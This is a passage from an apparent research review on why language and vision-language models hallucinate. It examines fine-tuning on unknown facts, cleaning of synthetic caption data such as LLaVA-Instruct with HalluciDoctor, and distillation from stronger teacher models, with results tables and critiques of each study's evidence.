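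Along with these errors, the model's attention shifted from the person's name to the surrounding words. Dang and colleagues reduced the damage, both on questions of the affected kind and on real-world facts, by penalising changes in the output of the attention layers. When they made known facts the last 20% of the training data, accuracy came close to that of a model trained on known facts alone, and it was higher than when the same examples were shuffled together. The late examples helped even with kinds of fact they did not include, which suggests that the model had not completely lost the old facts.

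Researchers disagree about where in the network the problem starts. Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, trained small models from scratch on invented biographies. When they fine-tuned these models on new people, performance on the old ones collapsed within a few hundred steps, while the attention patterns hardly changed. A toy network with no attention layers behaved much the same way, so they attributed the collapse to the feed-forward layers. Results from Kaplan and colleagues support this explanation, since training only the feed-forward layers caused as much forgetting as training the whole network. The weaker attention to names could result from changes elsewhere, although the success of the attention penalty suggests that this weakening contributes to the errors.

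Some forgetting also happens when models are fine-tuned without unknown facts. In *Gradual Learning*, Li, Fu and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned two open models only on MaybeKnown facts. Of the facts that had been HighlyKnown, 9% dropped to WeaklyKnown or Unknown in Qwen2-7B, but only 1% in LLaMA3-8B. Part of any such change is noise from repeating the test. A fall in accuracy after fine-tuning is therefore weak evidence about the effect of unknown facts unless a comparison model has been trained on known ones.

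### Rewriting answers to fit the model

Most of these experiments use short questions with one right answer. *Stick to What You Know* (Becker, Kemmler and colleagues, 2026) uses ordinary instruction data with long answers, which are closer to captions. In its method, Recall Rewrite, GPT-5 mini breaks each training answer into separate claims and writes five questions about every claim that requires knowledge. The model to be trained answers each question twice. A claim stays if at least two questions get an answer that supports it and no more than two get one that contradicts it. GPT-5 mini then rewrites the training answer without the claims that failed this test, or replaces it with a refusal if too little is left. For Qwen 3 4B, the method kept 79% of the claims that required knowledge.

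The researchers fine-tuned the base version of Qwen 3 4B on 3,468 examples and had it write about 500 people (Biography) and 500 varied subjects (WildHalu). An automatic checker compared each claim with Wikipedia or search results. The table also includes UNITcut, an earlier method that deletes claims the model assigns a low probability.

| Test | Training answers | Refusals | Supported claims | Share of claims supported |
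|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biography | original | 4 | 5,061 | 36.0% |
| Biography | UNITcut | 3 | 5,043 | 45.1% |
| Biography | Recall Rewrite | 252 | 2,561 | 56.2% |
| WildHalu | original | 2 | 8,059 | 76.6% |
| WildHalu | UNITcut | 0 | 8,111 | 81.2% |
| WildHalu | Recall Rewrite | 55 | 6,157 | 84.2% |

Recall Rewrite gave the most reliable texts, but the model refused to write half of the biographies and made half as many supported claims. FActScore, a commonly used score, counts each refusal as perfectly accurate, so the model's rise from 34.1 to 76.4 on biographies does not reflect these losses. UNITcut achieved less, but its result is easier to interpret because unsupported claims in the biographies fell from roughly 9,000 to 6,100 with almost no change in refusals or in the number of supported claims.

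Recall Rewrite also raised OLMo 3 7B's share of supported claims, from 37.3% to 47.3% on biographies and from 77.9% to 82.7% on WildHalu. The model's refusals on biographies rose from 3 to 120. FLAME, which trains a model on its own unchecked answers, did not help Qwen 3, because those answers contain the model's mistakes.

To isolate the effect of unknown claims, Becker and colleagues made three versions of the Qwen 3 training set with the same prompts and the same 302 refusals. All, half or none of the claims that required knowledge were known. With all known, 51.8% of the claims in the model's biographies were supported, and the model refused 214 times. With half known, the figures were 39.5% and 13 refusals, and with none known, 39.1% and 4. Half unknown was about as bad as all unknown, unlike the straight-line pattern in PaLM 2-S. The fall in refusals fits the TriviaQA result, because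 a lack of knowledge no longer predicts a refusal once the other training answers also contain unknown claims. Answers in the three sets differed somewhat in length, and the researchers ran this test on only one model.

Recall Rewrite lowered Qwen 3's average on four tests of coding, mathematics, instruction following and common misconceptions only slightly, from 69.8 to 68.9. The model lost about three points on instruction following because it refused 30 of the 541 prompts, mostly requests for creative writing. On questions containing invented concepts, it refused 66% of the unanswerable ones, up from 44%, but a larger share of its refusals were mistaken.

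### How far the parallel with images goes

The finding that guesses copy the training answers should carry over most directly, since a captioner also takes its guesses from captions of similar scenes. One could test this much as Kang and colleagues did with the letters B and C, by changing how the training captions describe illegible signs and checking whether the model's readings of new illegible signs change too. The counterpart to the random-label control would be to cut the same number of details at random, which should help less than cutting unseen details if the latter helps because the cuts match what the model cannot see.

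The timing of the damage probably won't carry over to captioners. PaLM 2-S got worse mostly while it was memorising unknown facts over many passes. A captioner gains little from memorising the sign in one photograph, and it can learn to guess without doing so. The models of Zucchet and colleagues first learned how common each answer was, and only much later which answer belonged to which person. A captioner could likewise learn early in training that desks usually have a mouse on them. Stopping early would not prevent that guess, though it might still limit any wider damage.

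Forgetting would also have to work differently in a captioner. A text model must recall a country's capital from its weights, but a captioner receives the colour of a monorail in the image vectors each time, so training could instead damage its ability to turn those vectors into words. If interference causes this damage, the objects most at risk would be those whose vectors resemble the unreadable ones, such as a small but still recognisable cup. Dang and colleagues found that attention moves from the name to the surrounding words, which suggests a more general risk that a captioner comes to attend less to the image. The text experiments do not establish either risk, so both need tests on images, with separate scores for clear, barely visible and invisible details.

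Scene context also makes it harder to tell what a model knows. In the trivia experiments, a guess at an Unknown fact was right at most about 3% of the time, so a right answer was good evidence of knowledge. But a captioner that answers "mouse" for every blur beside a laptop is right 60% of the time. Under the trivia experiments' categories, the blurs that are mice would count as HighlyKnown, even though the model cannot make out any of them. KnowAda, Yanuka and colleagues' method of questioning a model about its training captions, has the same problem. One way to tell seeing from guessing would be to repeat the questions with the object hidden and count a detail as seen only if the answers get worse.

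Because many of these guesses are right, cutting unseen details from captions should remove more correct statements than cutting unknown facts did in the UNITcut experiment. The loss will depend on the kind of detail, since a guess at the object beside a laptop is often right, but a guess at the name on a shop sign rarely is. If the results from invented biographies carry over, the text on signs is also riskier to train on, because a model with low-resolution input may be able to read almost none of it and so has few readable examples to learn from.

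## False statements in synthetic instruction data, and trials of removing them

Most of the experiments on text models used training answers that were correct but unknown to the model. The descriptions used to train early vision-language models are less reliable, because a text-only model wrote many of them without seeing the pictures. Hallucinations in the resulting models could therefore come from training on false details or on true ones that the model could not see. In 2023, several groups tried to find and remove the false statements or replace the data. Their models mostly hallucinated less, but the best-documented cleaning method could not reliably tell a false detail from a true one that is hard to see.

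### Descriptions written without the image

To make LLaVA-Instruct, Liu and colleagues first turned each COCO photograph into text. This text consisted of a handful of one-sentence captions and a list of object boxes, each giving an object's name and four numbers for the edges of the rectangle around it. For a photograph of people loading a car, the entry "person: [0.681, 0.242, 0.774, 0.694]" places someone between 68% and 77% of the way across the picture. According to *Multimodal Foundation Models* (2023), an overview of the field, GPT-4 interpreted such coordinates well and ChatGPT interpreted them poorly.

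The researchers wrote a few examples by hand as patterns for GPT-4 to follow. These were the only human annotations they collected for the set. GPT-4 then produced three kinds of text:

- 58,000 conversations, in which an assistant answers questions about the photograph as if looking at it. The questions cover what the objects are, how many there are, where they are and what they are doing.
- 23,000 detailed descriptions, each written in reply to one of 16 similar requests, such as "Describe the following image in detail".
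- 77,000 pieces of reasoning about what the image implies, such as the difficulties that the people in it face.

GPT-4's detailed description of the loading scene takes the black vehicle, the underground parking area and the trip from the captions. It also says that there are three people, one towards the left of the car, one in the middle and one on the right, which GPT-4 could work out from the boxes. It then adds that they are "all working together" to pack, but the boxes don't record what people are doing, and the caption about people trying to fit their luggage into an SUV doesn't say how many of them are helping.

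GPT-4 therefore had to take colours, postures and actions from the short captions or guess them, and a wrong guess puts a false detail into the training set. It also had the name and position of every object COCO's annotators had marked, even a person ten pixels tall, whom the student may be unable to see. Because GPT-4 wrote as if it were looking at the photograph, the text doesn't show which details it guessed.

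### Counting the false statements

Yu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *HalluciDoctor*, tried to measure how much of this data is wrong. They split the texts into sentences and counted those that mention an object absent from the image, a wrong relation between objects, or a wrong attribute such as colour, size or state. They checked relations and attributes only for objects that are in the image, so that one invented object would not count as three errors. They also checked the much smaller instruction set of MiniGPT-4, another open model from 2023. ChatGPT had produced that set by refining existing detailed descriptions.

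| Training set | Examples | Nonexistent object | Wrong relation | Wrong attribute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Instruct | 158,000 | 28.1% | 36.0% | 33.7% |
| MiniGPT-4's instruction set | 3,500 | 22.6% | 35.6% | 31.6% |

Yu and colleagues also give a single, often-quoted figure of 32.6% for the hallucinations in LLaVA-Instruct. It equals the mean of the three rates in the table, so it is not the share of sentences that contain an error. That share could be anywhere from 36.0%, if the same sentences contained all the errors, to 97.8%, if no sentence had more than one kind. The figure also does not measure the share of individual statements that are false, because one sentence can contain many statements.

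Software made these judgments. GroundingDINO, which detects objects named in text, labelled the objects, and BLIP, which scores how well a text matches an image, was used to check the relations and attributes. Both models can miss things. One of Yu and colleagues' examples of an object hallucination is the phrase "a few traffic lights", but a detector can easily overlook traffic lights at the far end of a street.

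How much this inflates the 28.1% depends on whether COCO's own boxes stayed on the reference list, which the paper does not specify. Yu and colleagues write only that they incorporated the machine labels because the existing annotations were incomplete. If the boxes stayed, a tiny annotated traffic light counts as present, and the 28.1% covers only objects that neither the annotators nor the detector labeled. If the machine labels replaced the boxes, some of the objects counted as nonexistent are in the image but the detector missed them.

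The rates for relations and attributes are probably less reliable, because a score for how well a phrase matches a picture is a crude way to tell whether a distant man is standing or sitting. GPT-4 had a list of objects but no list of actions or colours, so it would plausibly make more errors about relations and attributes than about objects. But MiniGPT-4's set, which ChatGPT did not write from boxes, shows the same pattern, so the pattern could also come from BLIP. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of checking depends on accurate annotations, and they used a different method to clean the data.

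### Three images inspected by hand

The audit seems to contradict Zhai and colleagues' claim that GPT-4 invented no objects and only repeated hard-to-see ones from COCO's lists. They support this claim with three images, each printed with its caption and COCO's labels.

The first image shows a room with a television. COCO lists one person, with only the knees visible, and three remote controls, some of them small. GPT-4 wrote that the person seems to be sitting or standing behind the table, probably watching a video game or waiting for a turn. The person is in the image, but GPT-4 guessed the posture and the activity.

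The second image shows an orange tram in city traffic, with people behind one of its windows. Zhai and colleagues found these passengers hard for even a human to count. COCO lists five people. GPT-4's caption also describes five, but places them all in the street: one crossing in front of the tram with a garbage bag, one close by, two more nearby and a woman with a handbag. If COCO's five include passengers, the caption has the right number of people but puts some of them in the wrong place.

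The third image shows two people at a restaurant table, one of them visible mainly as a pair of hands. COCO's object list includes one bowl and no plates, though Zhai and colleagues counted four plates. GPT-4's caption mentions white dishes, perhaps because one of the short captions did. A checker that relied only on that list would mark the dishes as a hallucination.

The two findings conflict less than they appear to, because the studies tested different things. Zhai and colleagues checked whether GPT-4 had added objects that were not in its input, while Yu and colleagues checked whether software could confirm each object, relation and attribute in the picture. A caption that wrongly places a tram passenger on the pavement passes the first test but should fail the second. An annotated object too small for the detector also passes the first test, but fails the second if the audit ignored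 COCO's boxes.

They do conflict if Zhai and colleagues' statement applies to all of LLaVA-Instruct, but three images are far too few to support that. Zhai and colleagues also looked only at detailed descriptions, while almost half of the set consists of reasoning, where GPT-4 had to go beyond the annotations and had more opportunity to introduce new objects. *To See is to Believe* (2023) gives examples of wrong question-and-answer pairs from LLaVA's data. So LLaVA-Instruct contains false statements as well as true ones about objects that are hard to see, but neither the audit nor the inspection shows how many of each.

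*To See is to Believe* used GPT-4V to write new instruction data directly from images, then trained a model with LLaVA-1.5's architecture on this data in place of LLaVA-Instruct. Mixing LLaVA-Instruct back in could further improve overall results. This suggests that LLaVA-Instruct did more good than harm on general benchmarks despite its errors, but it does not show how the dataset affected hallucination.

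### Checking each claim with three models

HalluciDoctor, the cleaning method that Yu and colleagues built, works through a training text in five steps:

1. A parser breaks the text into short claims, such as "sky is cloudy" or "man next to river".
2. ChatGPT writes a question for each claim. For the cloudy sky, it asks what the weather is like.
3. Three vision-language models, BLIP-2, InstructBLIP and MiniGPT-4, answer the question from the image.
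4. A small language model scores the agreement between each answer and the claim, and HalluciDoctor averages the three scores.
5. ChatGPT removes every claim with an average below 0.5 and smooths the remaining text.

In symbols, the score of a claim a is

score(a) = [B(a, a₁) + B(a, a₂) + B(a, a₃)] / 3

where a₁, a₂ and a₃ are the three models' answers and B is the agreement score. If one model confirms the claim with a score of 0.9 and the others give answers that score 0.2 and 0.1, the average is 0.4 and the claim goes. The idea is that models looking at the same image tend to agree about what is there and to give varying answers about what is not.

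The cleaned version of LLaVA-Instruct was about 9% shorter. Under the original audit's measure, the share of sentences with a nonexistent object fell from 28.1% to 8.3%, with a wrong relation from 36.0% to 20.7%, and with a wrong attribute from 33.7% to 17.1%. MiniGPT-4's set became about 13% shorter, and its rates for the same three errors fell to 13.3%, 21.7% and 23.8%.

These figures come from comparing one set of models with another, so human ratings are more informative. Yu and colleagues had people rate 200 examples from each version of LLaVA-Instruct. The total accuracy score rose from 371 to 451, while the quality score hardly changed, from 412 to 405. If the raters used the 0-to-3 scale from the paper's other human evaluation, the maximum was 600. The rise in accuracy is good evidence that many of the deleted claims were false, because deleting a true claim would not make a text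 seem more accurate to a rater. But it does not show how many true claims were also deleted.

One printed example suggests that some did. The original text describes a girl reading on the floor of a purple living room, with a couch, two chairs, three potted plants, two teddy bears and a bird near the top of the scene. The cleaned text keeps all three plants but leaves out the bird, the positions of the chairs and the detail that the teddy bears are on the floor. It also calls the living room just a room. GPT-4 seems unlikely to have invented a bird in a living room, and the bird's position near the top of the scene sounds like information from a bounding box. COCO's annotators may well have marked a bird that the three models failed to detect.

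### Results of training on the cleaned set

Yu and colleagues then fine-tuned two models with 7 billion parameters, MiniGPT-4 and mPLUG-Owl, on the original and cleaned sets. They asked each model to describe in detail 500 images that were not in LLaVA-Instruct, and counted the sentences with each kind of error. The last column of the table gives the total score on MME, a benchmark of yes-or-no questions about perception and reasoning.

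| Model | Training set | Nonexistent object | Wrong relation | Wrong attribute | MME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGPT-4 | original | 35.0% | 34.8% | 26.3% | 1,149 |
| MiniGPT-4 | cleaned | 19.6% | 20.5% | 21.9% | 1,207 |
| mPLUG-Owl | original | 32.6% | 32.0% | 29.1% | 1,243 |
| mPLUG-Owl | cleaned | 22.2% | 21.1% | 24.2% | 1,325 |

Hallucination fell substantially in both models, and neither scored worse on MME. MiniGPT-4's accuracy on POPE also rose, from 75.1% to 79.1% on random objects, from 65.6% to 74.0% on frequent ones and from 63.2% to 68.5% on co-occurring ones. Yu and colleagues said the descriptions were of similar length but did not report coverage, so the models may have named fewer objects. This is unlikely to explain the whole improvement, because the share of objects named by MiniGPT-4 that were absent from the image also fell, from 12.0% to 5.9%.

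The paper's headline result, a 44.6% relative reduction in hallucination, reflects both cleaning and a second treatment. Yu and colleagues suspected that models also hallucinate objects that usually appear together, such as cars and roads, so they added training images with objects pasted into scenes where those objects rarely occur. Cleaning alone cut MiniGPT-4's average across the paper's six error rates by about 37%.

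For mPLUG-Owl, the MME scores listed for the original data match, to two decimal places, those that Liu, Lin and colleagues reported for the released model, which had already trained on LLaVA's data. Yu and colleagues may therefore have used the released model as their baseline instead of training one under the same conditions, so part of the difference in scores could come from extra or different training.

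MiniGPT-4 became more capable but less accurate when it was trained on the original LLaVA-Instruct instead of its own instruction set. After training on its own 3,500 examples, the model scored 849 on MME, and 23.7% of the sentences in its descriptions contained a nonexistent object. With LLaVA-Instruct, the MME score rose to 1,149, but the share of such sentences rose to 35.0%. Training on the cleaned LLaVA-Instruct kept the MME gain and reduced that share to below 23.7%.

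The models mentioned nonexistent objects more than twice as often as their training data did. After cleaning, 8.3% of the training sentences mentioned such an object, compared with 19.6% of the sentences MiniGPT-4 wrote and 22.2% of those mPLUG-Owl wrote. The gap is only approximate because the reference labels for the training and test images were not identical. Still, copying false statements can hardly explain all the errors when the gap is this large. Guesses like those in the laptop example could account for some of the rest.

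Yu and colleagues trained only one linear layer in MiniGPT-4's connector. The language model's weights did not change, so training cannot have strengthened links between words inside it, which is how Zhai and colleagues' account would explain hallucination. Cleaning the data still cut object errors by almost half. The linear layer can change how the language model writes, much as a different prompt would, for instance by making it list more background objects. This suggests that training data can raise or lower hallucination without changing the language model's weights, at least in a model with MiniGPT-4's design.

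### How strict to be

Yu and colleagues also varied the score below which HalluciDoctor deletes a claim. The next table gives the hallucination rate in MiniGPT-4's descriptions, averaged over object, relation and attribute errors, counted both by sentence and by individual item.

| Deletion threshold | Average hallucination rate | MME |
|---|---|---|
| no cleaning | 21.7% | 1,149 |
| 0.1 | 19.9% | 1,153 |
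| 0.3 | 16.1% | 1,179 |
| 0.5 | 13.8% | 1,207 |
| 0.7 | 14.2% | 1,013 |
| 0.9 | 13.6% | 739 |

A claim needs the support of roughly one model at a threshold of 0.3, two at 0.5 and all three at 0.7. These counts would be exact if every agreement score were either 0 or 1, but scores also fall in between. Raising the threshold as far as 0.5 reduced hallucination and slightly improved MME scores. Raising it further greatly reduced the model's ability, with almost no benefit. At 0.9, MiniGPT-4 scored lower on MME than it had with only its own 3,500 examples. Yu and colleagues suggest that at very high thresholds HalluciDoctor deletes nearly all claims, including accurate ones.

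This weakens the case for removing every claim about details a model might not be able to see. If the remaining hallucinations came mainly from unseen details in the training texts, deleting more doubtful claims should have continued to reduce them. But the stricter thresholds also deleted claims about clearly visible objects whenever one of the three models answered badly or used different words, so the training texts lost much of their useful content. A more accurate test of what the student can see might allow more doubtful claims to be removed with less of this loss.

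### False details, unseen details, or both?

Yu and colleagues take their results as evidence that errors in the training data cause hallucination. However, their method shows only that three models from 2023 do not confirm a claim, which doesn't establish that the claim is false, because such models were unreliable. In Zhai and colleagues' tests, InstructBLIP answered only 72% of POPE's questions about co-occurring objects correctly, and 72% of its long captions mentioned at least one absent object.

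The three models are also closely related. InstructBLIP started from BLIP-2, and MiniGPT-4 took its vision encoder from BLIP-2. If that encoder loses the detail needed to recognise a distant bird, probably none of the three models can confirm that the bird is there. HalluciDoctor then deletes it from the caption, even if a person with good eyesight could find it in the photograph.

MiniGPT-4 was one of the three checking models as well as one of the two students, and the other two checkers had closely related vision encoders. The cleaning therefore came close to removing what MiniGPT-4 itself could not perceive, which is the remedy implied by the argument about unseen details. Averaged over the three kinds of error, cleaning reduced the share of sentences with an error by 11.4 percentage points in MiniGPT-4 and by 8.7 in mPLUG-Owl, the other student. This is weak evidence that captions should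 match what the student can perceive, because the two models differ in many other ways, including which of their parts Yu and colleagues trained.

The match with the student's perception is also imperfect, because the checking models can guess. Suppose the three models receive the earlier photographs of a laptop beside a blurred object, and all three answer "mouse" every time. HalluciDoctor would then keep the object in the 60 captions that name a mouse and delete it from the 40 that name a cup or a phone, although all 100 captions are correct. A student trained on the result would assign a 60% probability to "mouse" and 40% to ending the sentence after the laptop. If it always picked the most likely continuation, it would still write "mouse" every time and be wrong in 40 images. If it drew its words at random, wrong mentions would fall from 55.5 to 24 per 100 images, but it would never mention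 a cup or a phone. In this case, cleaning removes only the correct details that the checking models failed to guess. Cleaning could also keep false details that are easy to guess, since three models that associate roads with cars may all confirm a car that is not there.

The trial shows that removing claims that other models cannot confirm makes a student model hallucinate less, at least for the two models tested. Judging by the human ratings, false details probably account for a good part of the effect. It is unclear how much comes from true details that the models could not see, because the cleaned set contains fewer of both. To find out, people with full-size photographs would have to sort the deleted claims into true and false. Researchers could then train one copy of the model without the false claims, another without the true claims that the models had missed, and a third with the same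 number of claims deleted at random. The third copy would show how much of the benefit comes simply from shorter descriptions.

### Replacing or rewriting the data

Liu, Lin and colleagues created new data instead of repairing the old. For their set of 400,000 examples, LRV-Instruction, a text-only GPT-4 again worked from annotations, but from richer ones. These came from Visual Genome, where a typical image has 21 captioned regions. To leave less room for false details, the team told GPT-4 to keep answers under 30 words and removed longer ones. Ten expert annotators checked 500 examples and found 85% of the answers acceptable.

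LRV-Instruction also contains instructions with false premises, which the model should reject. Some mention things that are not in the image, such as a hot-air balloon. Others give a real object the wrong attributes, such as describing a woman in clothes she is not wearing, or get a name, date or event wrong. Earlier datasets had almost no such examples, which may explain why models answered yes to nearly everything.

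After Liu, Lin and colleagues replaced the LLaVA data in mPLUG-Owl's training with LRV-Instruction, the model's accuracy on POPE's yes-or-no questions rose from 52% to 86% for random objects and from 57% to 73% for frequent ones, but only from 60% to 65% for co-occurring ones, where the false answer was most plausible. On the researchers' own test, GPT-4 graded the accuracy of the model's answers at 8.9 out of 10 when an instruction mentioned an absent object, but at 6.5 when it gave a real object the wrong attributes. Judging attributes requires finer perception, and the researchers concluded that future models would need stronger vision encoders.

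They also varied the balance of true and false premises in training. With twice as many true premises as false ones, the model correctly answered 95% of the test questions with a true premise. With equal numbers, it got 92% of these right and at least 80% of those with a false premise. When trained only on false premises, it correctly answered just 10% of the true-premise questions, because it had learned to answer no. Kang and colleagues found the same copying of frequencies in text models. A better POPE score can therefore come from a change in how often a model answers yes, even if its perception hasn't improved.

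Other researchers did not fully reproduce these gains. Liu, Lin and colleagues reported an MME score of 1,627 for mPLUG-Owl with LRV-Instruction, whereas Yu and colleagues obtained 1,273. In Yu and colleagues' tests of long descriptions, the share of sentences mentioning a nonexistent object fell only from 32.6% to 30.8% in mPLUG-Owl, though it fell from 35.0% to 24.9% in MiniGPT-4. On POPE, MiniGPT-4 did worse with LRV-Instruction than with the original LLaVA-Instruct, scoring 64.4% against 75.1% for random objects. The two datasets also differ in their images, annotations, tasks, answer lengths and premises, so even a clear improvement would be weak evidence about the effect of over-detailed captions. For example, LRV-Instruction's 30-word limit on answers removes details the model cannot perceive along with false ones.

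Yu and colleagues' comparison also includes VIGC (visual instruction generation and correction). They class VIGC among the methods that need extra modules, so comparing its results with the others is not a direct comparison of training sets. Its descriptions had a nonexistent object in 15.2% of sentences, a wrong relation in 17.7% and a wrong attribute in 22.3%. The first two rates were lower than those of MiniGPT-4 trained on the cleaned LLaVA-Instruct, but so was VIGC's MME score, at 1,101 against 1,207.

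The results of a method called ReCaption are the hardest to reconcile with a simple account of false details. In *Mitigating Fine-Grained Hallucination by Fine-Tuning Large Vision-Language Models with Caption Rewrites*, Wang, He and colleagues (2023) took 500 captioned images from a set that MiniGPT-4's makers had curated. ChatGPT extracted the verbs, nouns and adjectives from each caption, then wrote five new captions that had to contain them, at a setting that varied its output so that each caption had different details. Because ChatGPT did not have the image, it could not check the details it added, and it kept any false words already in the caption. By HalluciDoctor's standards, the new captions could easily have been worse than the old ones.

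Yet further training on these captions improved the models' answers. MiniGPT-4's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, rose by 7 points on POPE and by 10 on a new set of 200 questions about relations, attributes and behaviour. mPLUG-Owl's rose by 1.3 and 3.7 points. With only 200 questions, the 3.7-point gain could easily be chance. Wang and colleagues chose not to use CHAIR, so these scores do not measure whether the models' long descriptions became more accurate.

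One possible explanation is that a model trained by imitation learns to reproduce details about as often as they appear in its training data. The extracted words appear in all five captions of an image, while the details that ChatGPT made up change from one caption to the next, so training pushes the model strongly towards the shared words and only weakly towards any particular invention. If this is right, a false detail does less damage when other captions of the same image leave it out. The same would apply to details the model cannot see, so giving each image several captions that mention different details might weaken the habit of guessing without anyone having to decide which details the model can see.

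## Fine-tuning on a stronger model's descriptions compared with the model's own

Fine-tuning the same student on richer descriptions is a more direct test than cleaning a training set. Researchers have tried this with GPT-4, GPT-4V and Qwen3-VL as teachers, and each time the student mentioned more objects that weren't in the image. But the students usually mentioned more objects overall, too.

### From 80,000 to 2.4 million examples

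Zhai and colleagues also included a third version of the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA in their comparison of LLaVA-Instruct with SVIT. This version had trained on only 80,000 examples, also written by GPT-4. The last two columns of the table give accuracy on POPE's questions about random and frequent objects.

| Training examples | CHAIR-S | CHAIR-I | Coverage | Words per caption | Objects per caption | POPE, random | POPE, frequent |
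|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80,000 | 72% | 19.7% | 32.7% | 92 | 9.2 | 73.1% | 59.9% |
| 158,000 | 82% | 25.3% | 33.6% | 110 | 9.3 | 75.8% | 65.1% |
| 2.4 million | 87% | 23.3% | 47.5% | 297 | 18.1 | 52.3% | 50.8% |

The captions named about 1.8 absent objects each after training on 80,000 examples, 2.4 after 158,000 and 4.2 after SVIT (objects per caption multiplied by CHAIR-I). They named almost the same number of objects in total after 80,000 and 158,000 examples, so more mentions cannot explain the rise from 1.8 to 2.4. Yet the same change in data improved POPE accuracy. The 80,000- and 158,000-example models may differ in more than their data. The scores for 80,000 examples exactly match those the paper lists elsewhere for a publicly released LLaVA, so Zhai and colleagues may not have trained that version themselves.

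Training on SVIT also roughly doubled the number of correct objects per caption, from 7 to 14. A model that correctly names 14 objects is still using the image, so its collapse on POPE, where it answered yes to nearly every question, looks more like a change in how it answers questions than in what it perceives. SVIT also differs from LLaVA-Instruct in size, length and detail, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of unseen details.

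### 1,200 descriptions from GPT-4V

*RLHF-V* (Yu, Yao and colleagues, 2023) reports a smaller test with a teacher that receives the image. The paper's main method, also called RLHF-V, starts from Muffin, an open model with a 13-billion-parameter language model. People corrected the false parts of 1,400 of Muffin's own answers, and the model learned to prefer the corrected versions. In an appendix, the researchers instead trained the model to imitate 1,200 long image descriptions by GPT-4V. The number of objects in the model's answers rose 1.8-fold.

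Annotators then marked the hallucinations in answers to 146 prompts, some of them requests for long descriptions and others short questions. The table gives the percentage of answers with each kind of error.

| Model | Objects | Positions | Numbers | Any error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muffin | 33.6 | 16.4 | 26.0 | 74.7 |
| Muffin, trained on short questions (VQAv2) | 34.3 | 17.1 | 17.1 | 65.1 |
| RLHF-V | 21.9 | 7.5 | 14.4 | 55.5 |
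| Model trained on GPT-4V's descriptions | 45.2 | 10.3 | 20.6 | 75.3 |
| GPT-4V itself | 22.6 | 12.3 | 11.0 | 45.9 |

The paper does not make clear whether the GPT-4V training came after the human corrections or replaced them, and the measured effect depends on which it was. Every kind of error increased compared with RLHF-V, but compared with the original Muffin, errors about positions and numbers decreased and the total hardly changed. Only object errors increased against all three possible starting points, by at least 11 percentage points, or about 16 of the 146 answers.

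The extra mentions account for much of that difference. If every mention has the same independent chance of being wrong, 1.8 times as many mentions would raise RLHF-V's 21.9% to about 36%, and less accurate mentions would have to account for the remaining nine points. Starting from Muffin's 33.6%, the same calculation gives 52%, which is more than the 45.2% the annotators found and would mean that the model had become slightly more accurate per mention.

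Copying GPT-4V's mistakes is unlikely to explain the whole rise. GPT-4V mentioned 2.1 times as many objects as RLHF-V, but only 22.6% of its answers contained an object error, half the student's rate. The student learned to write in nearly as much detail as GPT-4V, but less accurately. Yu and colleagues cite Schulman's argument and conclude that the best teacher is one that matches the student's abilities, not the strongest available.

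### The OSCAR pilot

The most direct test is a pilot study by Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) in *Online Self-Calibration Against Hallucination in Vision-Language Models*. They used Qwen3-VL-8B, a recent open model, to write detailed descriptions of images from LLaVA-Instruct, then fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5-7B on 2,500, 5,000, 7,500 or 10,000 of these descriptions.

Before this training, the student scored an F1 of 85.87 on POPE, and the teacher scored 88.91. Every fine-tuned version of the student scored below 85.87, and the score kept falling as the number of descriptions grew. If the student had picked up some of the teacher's ability, its score should have moved towards 88.91. Hallucination in free descriptions also got worse on AMBER.

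In a related experiment, Chen and colleagues compared 10,000 descriptions from the teacher, 10,000 from LLaVA-1.5 itself, and 10,000 of LLaVA's descriptions chosen by OSCAR, the paper's proposed method. The table uses three AMBER measures: the share of mentioned objects that are absent from the image, the share of descriptions that contain a hallucination, and "Cog", which counts absent objects of the kind people also tend to imagine.

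| Further training of LLaVA-1.5-7B | Absent objects | Descriptions with a hallucination | Cog |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 7.6% | 31.2% | 3.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B's descriptions | 9.2% | 62.7% | 6.1% |
| LLaVA's own descriptions | 7.5% | 30.6% | 3.4% |
| LLaVA's own, chosen by OSCAR | 4.5% | 15.4% | 1.4% |

The rise from 31.2% to 62.7% brings the model to about the teacher's own hallucination rate by this measure. *SARGO* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen3-VL-8B on AMBER without further training and found that 60.5% of its descriptions contained a hallucination. It mentioned far more than LLaVA-1.5 does (74.7% coverage against 49.6%), and 7.8% of the objects it mentioned were absent from the images.

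If each mention has an independent chance p of being wrong, a description with n mentions contains at least one error with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. The figures in the table then imply about 5 mentions per description before training and 10 after it, compared with 11 for the teacher. At the original error rate of 7.6%, ten mentions would put a hallucination in 55% of descriptions. By this rough estimate, about three quarters of the increase in descriptions with hallucinations comes from mentioning more objects and a quarter from a higher error rate per mention. Chen and colleagues do not report coverage for these runs, so it is unclear how many of the additional mentions were correct.

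### Why a fall on yes-or-no questions matters

Longer descriptions cannot directly lower a POPE score, and many of the objects in its questions are easy to see. If only the narrow claim is true, training on unseen details should not affect the questions about those objects. A student that does worse on those questions has lost some of its ability to use or report visual information. The fall in F1 is therefore the pilot's best evidence for the broad claim.

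The evidence is still indirect. POPE takes its objects from COCO's annotations, which include tiny and half-hidden ones, and a single F1 score does not show whether the new errors involve those or large, obvious ones. The paper's illustration of the problem has examples of both kinds. The teacher's description includes a mouse near a laptop, a green glass object in a corner and a floor lamp in the background, while the student's includes an invented poster, mirror above the fireplace and blue wall. An error about something as hard to overlook as a wall would fit the broad claim, but one picture is weak evidence of how common such errors are.

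F1 can also fall because a model becomes more or less inclined to answer yes. In *Beyond Seeing*, Alqahtani, Alharthi and Behzad (2026) trained LLaVA-1.5-7B to prefer more accurate descriptions. The share of its AMBER descriptions containing a hallucination fell from 35.9% to 25.1–26.9%, depending on the variant, but F1 on POPE's co-occurring objects also fell, from 84.18 to about 83.9 in the variants with valid scores. These models were right slightly more often when they answered yes, but they missed more of the objects that were there. Because F1 can fall slightly even when descriptions become more accurate, accuracy split by object size, together with the share of yes answers, would show much more clearly what happened in the pilot.

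### What the comparisons leave uncontrolled

Besides adding details that the student may not be able to see, a change of teacher alters several other things:

- Length. Students trained on richer descriptions also mention more objects.
- Style. Qwen3-VL and LLaVA-1.5 word and order their descriptions differently, and the student has to learn the new style along with the new content.
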